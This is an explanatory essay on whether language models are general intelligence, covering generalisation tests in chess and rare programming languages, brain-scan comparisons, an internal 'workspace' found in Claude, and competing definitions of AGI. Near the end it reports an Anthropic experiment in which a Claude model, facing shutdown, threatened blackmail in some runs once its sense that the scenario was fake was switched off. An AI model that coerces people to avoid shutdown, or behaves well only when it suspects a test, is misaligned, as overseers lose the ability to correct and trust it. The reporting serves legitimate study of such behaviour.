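According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes that this breadth comes from language itself. He argues that a language model trains on one task, just as a chess engine does, but that predicting the next word requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it becomes capable of an open-ended range of other tasks. The system can also use other software for tasks it does poorly. On these grounds, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived.

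Some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do math, play chess and compose music, which suggests that human reasoning doesn't depend entirely on language. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models are different because nothing in them cleanly separates language from reasoning.

The evidence from games counts against the strongest version of his claim. When DeepMind's team tested ordinary Gemini models on the games that SIMA 2 had trained on, the smaller model succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and the larger at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. The team concluded that pretraining on words and pictures doesn't produce skilled control and that developers have to train it explicitly.

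Astra's results in the simulated household support the weaker claim that a model can do many physical tasks through language if it has tools that turn written commands into movements and can look at the result of each command before giving the next. Some of SIMA 2's tasks lasted only three seconds, which leaves little time to check results between commands. Language may therefore help models much more with tasks that divide into written steps than with tasks that depend on quick reactions.

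Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much data the models need. He tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less than the whole internet. His objection concerns how efficiently a model learns and leaves open how many tasks it can do.

### Generalising, or filling in between known examples

A competing explanation is that models interpolate, filling in gaps between examples in their training data. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can estimate it at one, but can't use the same method to predict next month's weather. If the training data covers most of what people have written, nearly every request falls between examples it contains, so a model can look general without being able to handle anything really new. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that models can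 learn a task in a suitable training environment but struggle with tasks they haven't been trained on.

Ordinary benchmarks can't settle whether a model is applying its knowledge to a new task, because the questions may be in its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers hid an answer option in questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and asked models to supply it. Leading commercial models did so far more often than expected by chance. Other researchers therefore alter familiar problems or invent new ones, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles.

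Chess allows a neat version of this test because its rules never change. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models 1,500 positions of three kinds. Some were openings that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of expert games. Others came from ten random moves by each side and appear nowhere in the database. The rest had pieces scattered over the board at random, within the rules. With reasoning turned down to its lowest setting, two recent models proposed illegal moves at these rates:

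| | Familiar openings | After random moves | Pieces scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

A player who has learned how a knight moves still knows it when the other pieces are in unusual places. The rise in illegal moves is therefore good evidence that the models had partly learned what usually happens on a chessboard instead of the rules. Claude also made a different kind of error, giving invalid chess notation in 14.4% of its answers.

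Letting a model reason for longer helped but didn't close the gap. With moderate reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5 reduced its average loss per move by 65% in the scattered positions, but it still lost about three pawns' worth of advantage per move, compared with about an eighth of a pawn in familiar openings. The scattered positions may simply be harder, and Pleiss and colleagues had no human players for comparison. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra.

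Rare programming languages provide another test. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a program in Whitespace consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five rare languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. Adding three solved examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, so in-context learning helped far less here than it does with capital cities.

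The results changed when the models had a proper workspace. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could run programs as often as they liked and had three submissions for each problem. GPT-5.4, which had solved almost nothing in the earlier experiment, solved 99.7%. The weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%.

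On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program about thirteen times as long, which passed every test. When the researchers banned this method, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

Both sides can cite this result. The agents handled an unfamiliar language by turning the work into Python, which their training data covers thoroughly, so a defender of the interpolation view can say they were still relying on what they had learned in training. But people also solve new problems by reducing them to ones they know, and nobody had told the agents to do this. Even without that method, GPT-5.4 solved over a third of the Brainfuck problems once it could run its programs and correct them. Tests that allow only one attempt evidently understate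 what a model can do with something new.

Scarce training data can't fully explain the earlier failures either. Public code collections hold roughly sixteen times as many projects tagged Brainfuck as Whitespace, yet every agent did better in Whitespace. How awkward a language is seems to matter too. Performance falls as problems get stranger, sometimes drastically, but the stronger agents recover much of the loss when they can test their own work, so the evidence doesn't fully support either view.

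### Fixed weights and learning on the job

The agents' weights did not change during the programming experiment. What GPT-5.4 learned about Brainfuck was stored only in its session text and saved files. A person who spends a week with a new programming language remembers some of it for years, but a model that begins a new session without those files starts over.

Notes and files can make up for part of this. The strongest agents reused helper programs from one problem to the next, and the researchers found that this kind of learning can pass between models. Written advice drawn from Opus's sessions left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12 Brainfuck problems out of 80, but a small library of Python helper code raised it to 64. The same library barely helped the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from 4 to 7. Larchenko and colleagues let Astra practise with the household robot, then started every scored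 attempt from a frozen copy of that practice session, so the agent kept what it learned in practice but carried nothing from one scored attempt to the next.

Unlike a trained skill, a saved session takes up room in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, and the model has to process it again each time it is used. Moving the lessons into the weights takes more training, which can damage other skills. After SIMA 2 was trained on games, it scored 19.5% below the original Gemini model on graduate-level science questions and 15.4% below it on a math competition. The developers call the loss modest and point out that training on actions alone can destroy a model's ability to converse.

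Learning on the job is harder still, because it has to happen continually and without a developer preparing the data. In DeepMind's tests, people new to Minecraft and ASKA learned the basic mechanics within two or three tasks, so the team had to use their first attempts to measure a beginner's performance. SIMA 2 can also improve from its own play, but the process takes longer. In ASKA, a Gemini model scored recordings of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the developers trained the agent on the scored recordings over several rounds. Its average scores on a fixed set of tasks eventually passed 50, the threshold for success, and approached those of human players. The improvement lasted because each round of training changed the agent's weights.

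## Do these systems think like the human brain?

People often describe general AI as software that thinks like the human brain, which can mean that it gets the same results, uses a similar process or copies the brain's structure. To add 47 and 38, a child adds 7 and 8, writes down the 5, carries the 1 and arrives at 85. A pocket calculator gets the same answer by switching tiny circuits that represent ones and zeros, without following her steps. A program that carried the 1 as she does would use a similar process, even on an ordinary chip with no parts resembling neurons. A computer that simulated every cell in her brain would copy its structure and, if the simulation were accurate enough, would also make her mistakes.

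AGI, as most researchers define it, only has to match what people can do. Gubrud's 1997 definition compared machines with the brain but didn't require them to work the same way. Burnell and colleagues drew their list of mental abilities from psychology and neuroscience, but they judge a system by what it accomplishes and remain "agnostic to the underlying mechanisms". They think some features of human thought probably won't matter for machines, and that machines will probably have mental processes that people lack.

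The comparison has some basis in history. According to *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language*, engineers built language models for practical jobs, but the models' design goes back to "parallel distributed processing", a set of ideas that researchers developed to explain how the brain handles information.

### Learning, data and energy

The figures for brains are rough estimates, and developers publish less about their newest models than they did about older ones.

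| | Human brain | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Around 100 trillion | 175 billion weights in GPT-3, a trillion in Kimi K2.7 Code |
| Language experience | Around 100 million words by age ten | About 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, over 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 |
| Energy | About 20 watts | About 1,300 megawatt-hours to train GPT-3, about 0.24 watt-hours for a typical Gemini answer |
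| Learning after training | Connections keep changing | Weights normally stay fixed |

Models and brains also seem to learn by different rules. Developers correct a network's weights by backpropagation, which traces the error in the output back through the layers. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, seems to change mainly in response to local signals, such as how active the two neurons are, and to chemicals such as dopamine that spread over a wide area. Neuroscientists haven't found any wiring that could deliver a separate, exact correction to every synapse, although some have proposed ways a brain might approximate such corrections.

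Llama 3 was trained on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard. The comparison is slightly misleading, because the child also learns by looking, touching and moving, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The model also covers far more subjects than any child does. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to believe the two learn language in the same way.

AI's energy use is closer to the brain's than people tend to assume. By Google's own estimate, a typical text answer in 2025 used about as much energy as a brain uses in 45 seconds, although Bach, the AGI researcher, complains to Musser that current systems need vast computing power for even the simplest query. An agent that works for hours uses far more, and training GPT-3 took about as much energy as one brain uses in 7,000 years.

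### Predicting brain scans from a language model

Much of the evidence that models work like brains comes from brain scans. A volunteer listens to a story while a scanner records blood flow, a sign of activity, in thousands of small patches of the brain. Researchers run the same story through a language model and save the numbers inside it at each word. They use part of the recording to find a formula that predicts each patch's activity from the model's numbers, then test the formula on the rest. The model's brain score measures how closely the predictions match the recorded activity.

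In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) compared activity inside modern language models with brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories. They found that the models' activity maps onto brain responses to speech. The match improved when they added predictions that covered several timescales, which suggests that the brain predicts further ahead than the next word.

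Learning from language seems to be essential. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared models trained to fill gaps in text with similar models trained to fill gaps in protein sequences. The weakest text model had a brain score of 0.23, and none of the protein models scored above 0.03.

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models and reported that GPT-2 XL, a predecessor of GPT-3, accounted for 100% of the variation in one set of brain recordings, after allowing for noise. They took this as evidence that people also understand language by predicting it.

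A flaw in the test had inflated the score. Volunteers in that experiment read short passages one sentence at a time, and Schrimpf and colleagues picked the test sentences at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used to fit the formula. Brain activity drifts slowly, so neighbouring recordings look alike whatever the words are. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a baseline that had no information about language, only about which sentences were close together in time, and it scored higher than GPT-2 XL.

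In a later, fuller analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, the same group (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) found that the baseline accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL had explained in the reading experiment, and nearly all of what it had explained in an experiment where people listened to stories. When they set aside whole passages and stories for the test, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed significantly higher, so part of the match was real. They also found the flawed method in several follow-up studies, including *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, which had reported that models still predict brain activity after training on about as many words as a child hears.

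Hadidi and colleagues stress that many studies avoid these mistakes. A neuroscientist who reviewed their preprint in *Open reviews* (2025) agreed about the flaw but worried that readers would use it to dismiss the whole field. Schrimpf had also reported that models better at predicting the next word have higher brain scores. That link disappeared from his small datasets (ten, five and five people) with a sound test, but the reviewer notes that it held up in another team's scans of about 100 people. The reviewer, who works in this field, admits to checking a biased selection of papers.

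Even a sound brain score doesn't show why the model and the brain match. Feghhi and colleagues found that three simple features explained most of GPT-2 XL's score in the reading experiment: sentence length, the sentence's position in the passage and the general meanings of the words. Word senses and sentence structure explained only a little more.

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used scans of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Language models predicted activity in similar brain regions across all three languages. If a model processed a sentence in the same stages as a brain, its early layers should match the regions that handle speech first, and its later layers should match the regions that work out meaning. Yang and colleagues found little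 sign of this, because the pattern barely changed from layer to layer. Lists of numbers that represent each word the same way in every sentence often predicted brain activity about as well as a full model did. They conclude that models and brains share information about what words mean, which is a weaker similarity than processing words in the same way. Hadidi and colleagues, however, found that these fixed representations scored consistently lower than full models, so it's still unclear how much context contributes.

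Antonello and Huth's *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes another explanation. A model that learns to predict words may pick up features of language that are useful for many purposes, and the brain could use the same features without predicting anything. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) therefore sets a harder test by checking whether a model matches a brain in the same pattern as another person's brain does.

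Deliberately changing a model gives better evidence than a correlation does. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to match brain recordings badly while keeping their skill at predicting words. These models did worse on other language tasks, so whatever a model shares with the brain seems to help it use language. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* used a language model to look for patterns in the brain responses that GPT-2 XL predicted poorly. The main ones were social and emotional understanding and physical common sense, and extra training on those subjects improved the match. The study's two datasets consisted of stories, so it may have missed other gaps.

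### Do models take longer over harder problems?

People take longer to answer hard questions. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, behave similarly. Across seven kinds of task, the number of tokens a model wrote predicted how long people took. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning aligned closely with human reasoning.

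In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested this by making OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write more or less before it answered. On five of six tasks, its accuracy hardly changed. The model also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as when adding double-digit ones, which take people longer. They suggest that training paired harder problems with longer worked examples, and that the model reproduces this pattern. The tasks may have been easy enough for the model that extra steps couldn't help, but the addition result is hard to dismiss.

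They also cite Centaur, a language model whose developers presented it as a guide to theories of human thinking. In a test of short-term memory, it repeated 256 digits perfectly, whereas most people can repeat about seven.

### A workspace inside Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a different kind of similarity to the brain in the company's Claude models. They started from global workspace theory, an influential account of how the brain makes some information conscious. According to the theory, many specialised brain systems work at once outside awareness, doing things like keeping a person upright or working out the grammar of a sentence. A few pieces of information at a time enter a shared channel that the other systems can read, and these are the ones a person can describe and reason with.

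Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the model's equivalent in three steps:

1. They calculated how a small change to the numbers at one layer would alter the chance of the model producing each word, either immediately or later in the text.
2. They averaged the result over 1,000 passages, which left a pattern of activity for every word that the model is generally disposed to say.
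3. They called the collection of these patterns the J-space, and read its contents at any moment by checking which patterns were active.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers edited Claude's J-space to see what depended on it. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four different questions. Claude's answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so all four depended on the same internal pattern.

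Claude didn't use the J-space in the same way for routine work. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. After the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

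Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two of the scientists who developed the brain theory. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, were especially impressed that the J-space had emerged in training without anyone designing it. They had asked for a further test, in which Claude read a passage that implied France and had to name a different country. When the pattern for "France" was removed from the early part of the J-space, Claude wrongly named France about five times as often, though it could still name France when asked to. In people, the prefrontal cortex plays a similar role in holding back an obvious answer.

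Dehaene and Naccache also list several differences:

- Loops between brain regions keep a thought going in people, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token, and only its own output starts the next round.
- A thought enters human awareness suddenly, at a threshold. Later tests found something similar in Claude when the evidence was ambiguous, but Dehaene and Naccache still want a fuller demonstration.
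- People can hold three or four things in mind. The J-space holds about 25 word patterns, which may amount to only six or so separate ideas.
- A model's attention can reach any earlier token in a conversation equally well, however far back it is, but the conversation leaves no lasting trace in its weights.

The two scientists have an obvious interest in a finding that supports their own theory. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6, a Chinese open model, and is convinced that models have a kind of working memory. He doubts some of the finer details, however, and declines to judge whether the memory resembles a global workspace. Researchers at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, found the case for a workspace inconclusive. Gurnee and colleagues take no position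 on whether Claude experiences anything, and they acknowledge that their method detects only ideas that fit into a single token.

### Losing language and losing reasoning

In the J-space experiments, removing a small part of Claude's activity took away most of its multi-step reasoning but left its language fluent. This complicates Agüera y Arcas's claim to Musser that a language model has no clean split between language and reasoning.

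But the people with brain damage show the reverse, losing their words and keeping much of their reasoning. To show the same split in a model, someone would have to remove its language and find that it could still solve problems. The J-space is an unpromising place to look for this split, because the researchers defined each of its patterns by a word the model might say. In that respect, Claude's reasoning looks more closely tied to language than a person's.

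Training can move a model somewhat closer to the brain's division of labour. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes models that specialise in different mental abilities and better match the brain systems for those abilities. This makes them more useful for studying the brain, but their match with brain scans has the same limits as that of general models.

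### Projects that copy the brain

Some researchers try to copy the brain's structure. Whole-brain emulation would scan every neuron and connection in a brain and run the result as a simulation. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986, and decades later they still had no simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this wiring to build a simulation with very simple neurons, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to taste and trigger feeding.

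A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. In 2025, a large American project published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, and a human brain is more than a million times that size. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. An emulated person is therefore further off than better language models.

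Neuromorphic chips copy some features of the brain's hardware. Their artificial neurons send brief pulses only when needed, and their memory sits next to the circuits that use it, which saves energy. Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. It has little more than 1% as many neurons as the brain and uses up to about 130 times as much power. These machines are still research tools, and the leading language models run on conventional AI chips. A neuromorphic chip also needs a program to run, so building one doesn't determine how a machine should think.

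Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks researchers may one day reproduce the brain's way of learning without copying its wiring. In a series of essays begun in 2022, he divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from experience. The smaller part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn drives, such as hunger and the desire for approval, that steer what the larger part learns to want.

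An AI with only the learning part could become as capable as a person, but its drives would come from whatever reward its engineers wrote. Byrnes fears that a simple reward would produce an intelligent AI that doesn't care about people. He is trying to work out how the brain generates social feelings such as compassion, so that engineers would know what to build into an AI. His work is theoretical, and nobody has yet built the kind of AI he describes.

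### Does the danger depend on likeness?

Most of the concern about general AI doesn't depend on whether it thinks like a person. A system that can write convincing lies or break into a computer network can do harm however it works internally. Similarity to human thinking matters more when people try to predict what a system will do.

We judge other people by assuming that their abilities go together. Someone who plays a chess opening like a master knows how the pieces move, and someone who explains a calculation clearly probably did it that way. We can't safely assume either of these things about a language model. The models that Burnell and colleagues want to test will have uneven abilities, and in Pleiss's experiments a model could play familiar openings well and then make illegal moves in most of the scattered positions. Dehaene and Naccache point out that when a model adds two numbers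 and then explains how, the explanation has little to do with how it got the result, although they note that people misdescribe their own thinking too. Language models can therefore fail where a human tester wouldn't think to look.

Likeness to people doesn't guarantee safety either, because people behave better when they suspect that someone is testing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do the same in an Anthropic experiment set in a fictional office, where it discovered an executive's affair and his plan to shut it down. The model never resorted to blackmail, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" before it wrote anything. When the researchers switched off those and similar patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs.

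## How is generality defined and measured?

Skill at one task is a weaker sign of skill at others in a language model than in a person, so a few impressive results can't establish that a model is general. Researchers need a definition of generality that specifies which tasks count, how well a system must do them, and whether to test its skill or its ability to learn. They have proposed dozens of definitions, and a system can meet one but not another.

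### Success in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, animal or person. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that most of them describe an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a maze or anything else that responds to what an agent does. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter turned this idea into a formula:

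Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. μ (mu) is one of them.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it.
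- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up the results".

The set of environments, E, is infinite, so Legg and Hutter couldn't weight every environment equally. They gave simpler ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an IQ test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58.

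Suppose a guessing game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 10 (the real figures would be much larger). Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess computer that always wins at chess but earns nothing in the guessing game scores 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A crude learner that earns half the reward in the guessing game and none at chess scores 0.5 × 1/8, or about 0.06. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards above Deep Blue, which is far better at chess, because the simple program can learn something in almost any environment.

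Nobody can calculate a system's exact Υ, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and offers a computable version. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticizes the formula for giving the simplest problems a very high weight. In the example above, the guessing game counts 128 times as much as chess. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be small, but a ten-bit difference in K would change a weight about a thousandfold.

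They don't know how people would score. Much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they think a person might not score much higher than some learning programs.

### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can increase it by building in knowledge of a task or supplying enormous amounts of practice, and neither necessarily makes the system better at anything else. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

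Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To compare systems fairly, he takes account of three things:

- Priors are the knowledge that a system starts with.
- Experience is the amount of practice it gets.
- Generalisation difficulty is how hard it is to get from what the system practised to what it has to do in the test.

Roughly, his formula divides a task's generalisation difficulty by the sum of the priors and experience the system used to reach a given level of skill, then averages the results over many tasks. Suppose two systems learn to play the same game equally well. The game has a difficulty of 10 in arbitrary units, and both systems start with priors worth 2. One needs experience worth 3 and scores 10 ÷ (2 + 3) = 2. The other needs experience worth 98 and scores 10 ÷ (2 + 98) = 0.1. By this measure, the first is 20 times as intelligent.

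Chollet also separates the process of learning from the skill it produces. If a training procedure builds a network to play one game, he would look for intelligence in the procedure, because the finished network only applies what the procedure learned. Chatbots are hard to classify this way because their weights normally stay fixed during use, but they can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt.

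A test that compares AI fairly with people must rely only on knowledge people are born with. Chollet lists four kinds: lasting objects, things that act on goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. This rules out words, arrows and pictures of cats, and the ARC-AGI puzzles he built on this definition avoid them.

Under this approach, a system would have human-like generality if it could learn the full range of tasks that people can, as efficiently as they do. Chollet presents the definition as a useful tool, not as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

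### Levels of performance on a grid

Morris and colleagues, whose DeepMind grid separates performance from breadth, chose a definition that is easier to apply to products. Their Levels of AGI framework has five levels above zero:

| Level | Performance required | Example in the narrow column | Example in the general column, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU | ChatGPT |
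| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish | None |

A system reaches a level in the general column only if it performs at that level on most mental tasks, so expert-level coding and weak arithmetic don't average out to "Competent". Competent AGI best matches what most earlier writers meant by "AGI".

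Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that sorting systems into two columns, narrow and general, hides differences in breadth. AlphaZero plays three board games but goes in the same column as Stockfish, which plays one. They proposed grading breadth on its own scale. This would help classify today's models, whose makers keep adding abilities without crossing an obvious line between narrow and general.

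### A score out of 100

Neither the grid nor Chollet's definition specifies which tasks a general system must do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the list in *A Definition of AGI*. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI. They define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

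To find out what that involves, they turned to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, each with narrower ones under it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted tests for people to measure them. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
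|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Math | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Tasks that test long-term memory storage include recalling yesterday's grocery list or following a new company format that a colleague explained earlier in the week. Both models scored zero, which is consistent with their weights staying fixed between conversations. Both also scored 0 out of 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

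Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. These gains make the model broader but are little evidence about whether it reasons better. Reasoning and math account for another 13 points.

The total also depends heavily on the decision to weight all ten abilities equally. The same results give very different totals under other rules:

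| Rule for combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% each, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Only knowledge, reading and writing, and math | 60% | 97% |
| Storing memories counts for half, the other nine share the rest | 15% | 32% |
| The lowest of the ten scores | 0% | 0% |

Someone who wants help with homework might prefer the second rule, while an employer who wants a machine that learns a job over several months might prefer the third. The weights within each ability matter too. Planning is worth one point, the same as keeping a musical beat, though planning probably matters more for most uses of AI.

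Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They add that developers can use a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model with a very large context window can reread a whole project each time, which looks like remembering it. But this becomes expensive and eventually fails on work that takes weeks.

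### A profile in place of one score

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 does not give a total score. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier proposals, including those of Chollet and Hendrycks, leave out parts of human thought and lack solid comparisons with people. Without such comparisons, it is hard to know what an ordinary graduate would score on Hendrycks's scale, where 100% means mastery of everything it lists.

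They divide thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Their protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many private tasks for each faculty, including some that are easy for people but hard for machines.
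2. A demographically representative sample of adults, all with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of these adults the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its profile.

This approach doesn't average scores across faculties, so a system that beats 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning still shows a serious weakness. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls well short in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They treat a score above the median (the middle person's score) in all ten faculties as evidence that a system matches the mental abilities of at least half the people sampled.

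Few people are above the median in all ten faculties, so that milestone is harder to reach than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in 1,024 would be (½ to the tenth power). The real share would be larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but a machine that passed would still be more consistent than most people.

Burnell and colleagues have so far only proposed their method, illustrating it with invented systems. They say that good benchmarks are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also want to test a complete system, including its harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions), but this can make it unclear which ability a test measures. If a model can search the web during a history quiz, for example, the quiz measures its searching more than its memory. Their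 partial remedy is to give the human volunteers the same tools.

### Economic value and who does the adapting

Other definitions are based on economic results rather than mental abilities. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The measure of success would be what work employers can hand over to machines. This is closer to what many people want to know and harder to satisfy by training on test questions. However, "most economically valuable work" includes a lot of physical work, and how much work machines do depends on prices and laws as well as ability.

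Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject profit as a measure because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also make billions. A system as general as a person might also make very little money if its owner gave it away.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), a self-published book, proposes judging generality by who adapts a system instead of how many tasks it can do. A system is narrow if people have to change it from the outside whenever its circumstances change. Most of today's general-purpose models count as narrow under this definition, because people adapt them to each new setting by rewriting prompts, connecting databases or training them further.

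Kriuk measures adaptivity by counting the settings that people must choose for each task. The index is (1 − h ÷ h_max) × ρ, where h is the number of settings the system needs, h_max is the number a hand-tuned specialised system needs, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialised system's. If the specialised system needs 50 settings and the system being measured needs 5 while performing 95% as well, the index is (1 − 0.1) × 0.95, or about 0.86.

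The definition accounts for the time people usually spend getting a model to work, which benchmark scores leave out. But Kriuk counts choosing a prompt as tuning, and people also need instructions when they start a new job. The definition is more persuasive if it counts only help with doing the task, not explanations of what the task is. On that reading, the programming agents in Sharma's experiments adapted themselves, because nobody told them to write Python programs that generated Brainfuck. Kriuk's book presents no experiments, and Kriuk acknowledges that developers could improve a system's index by hiding their choices inside the system.

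### One system, several verdicts

These definitions measure different things, so more evidence about a model won't necessarily bring their supporters together. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, and checked it against the main families of definition:

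| Family of definition | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of performance and breadth | No |
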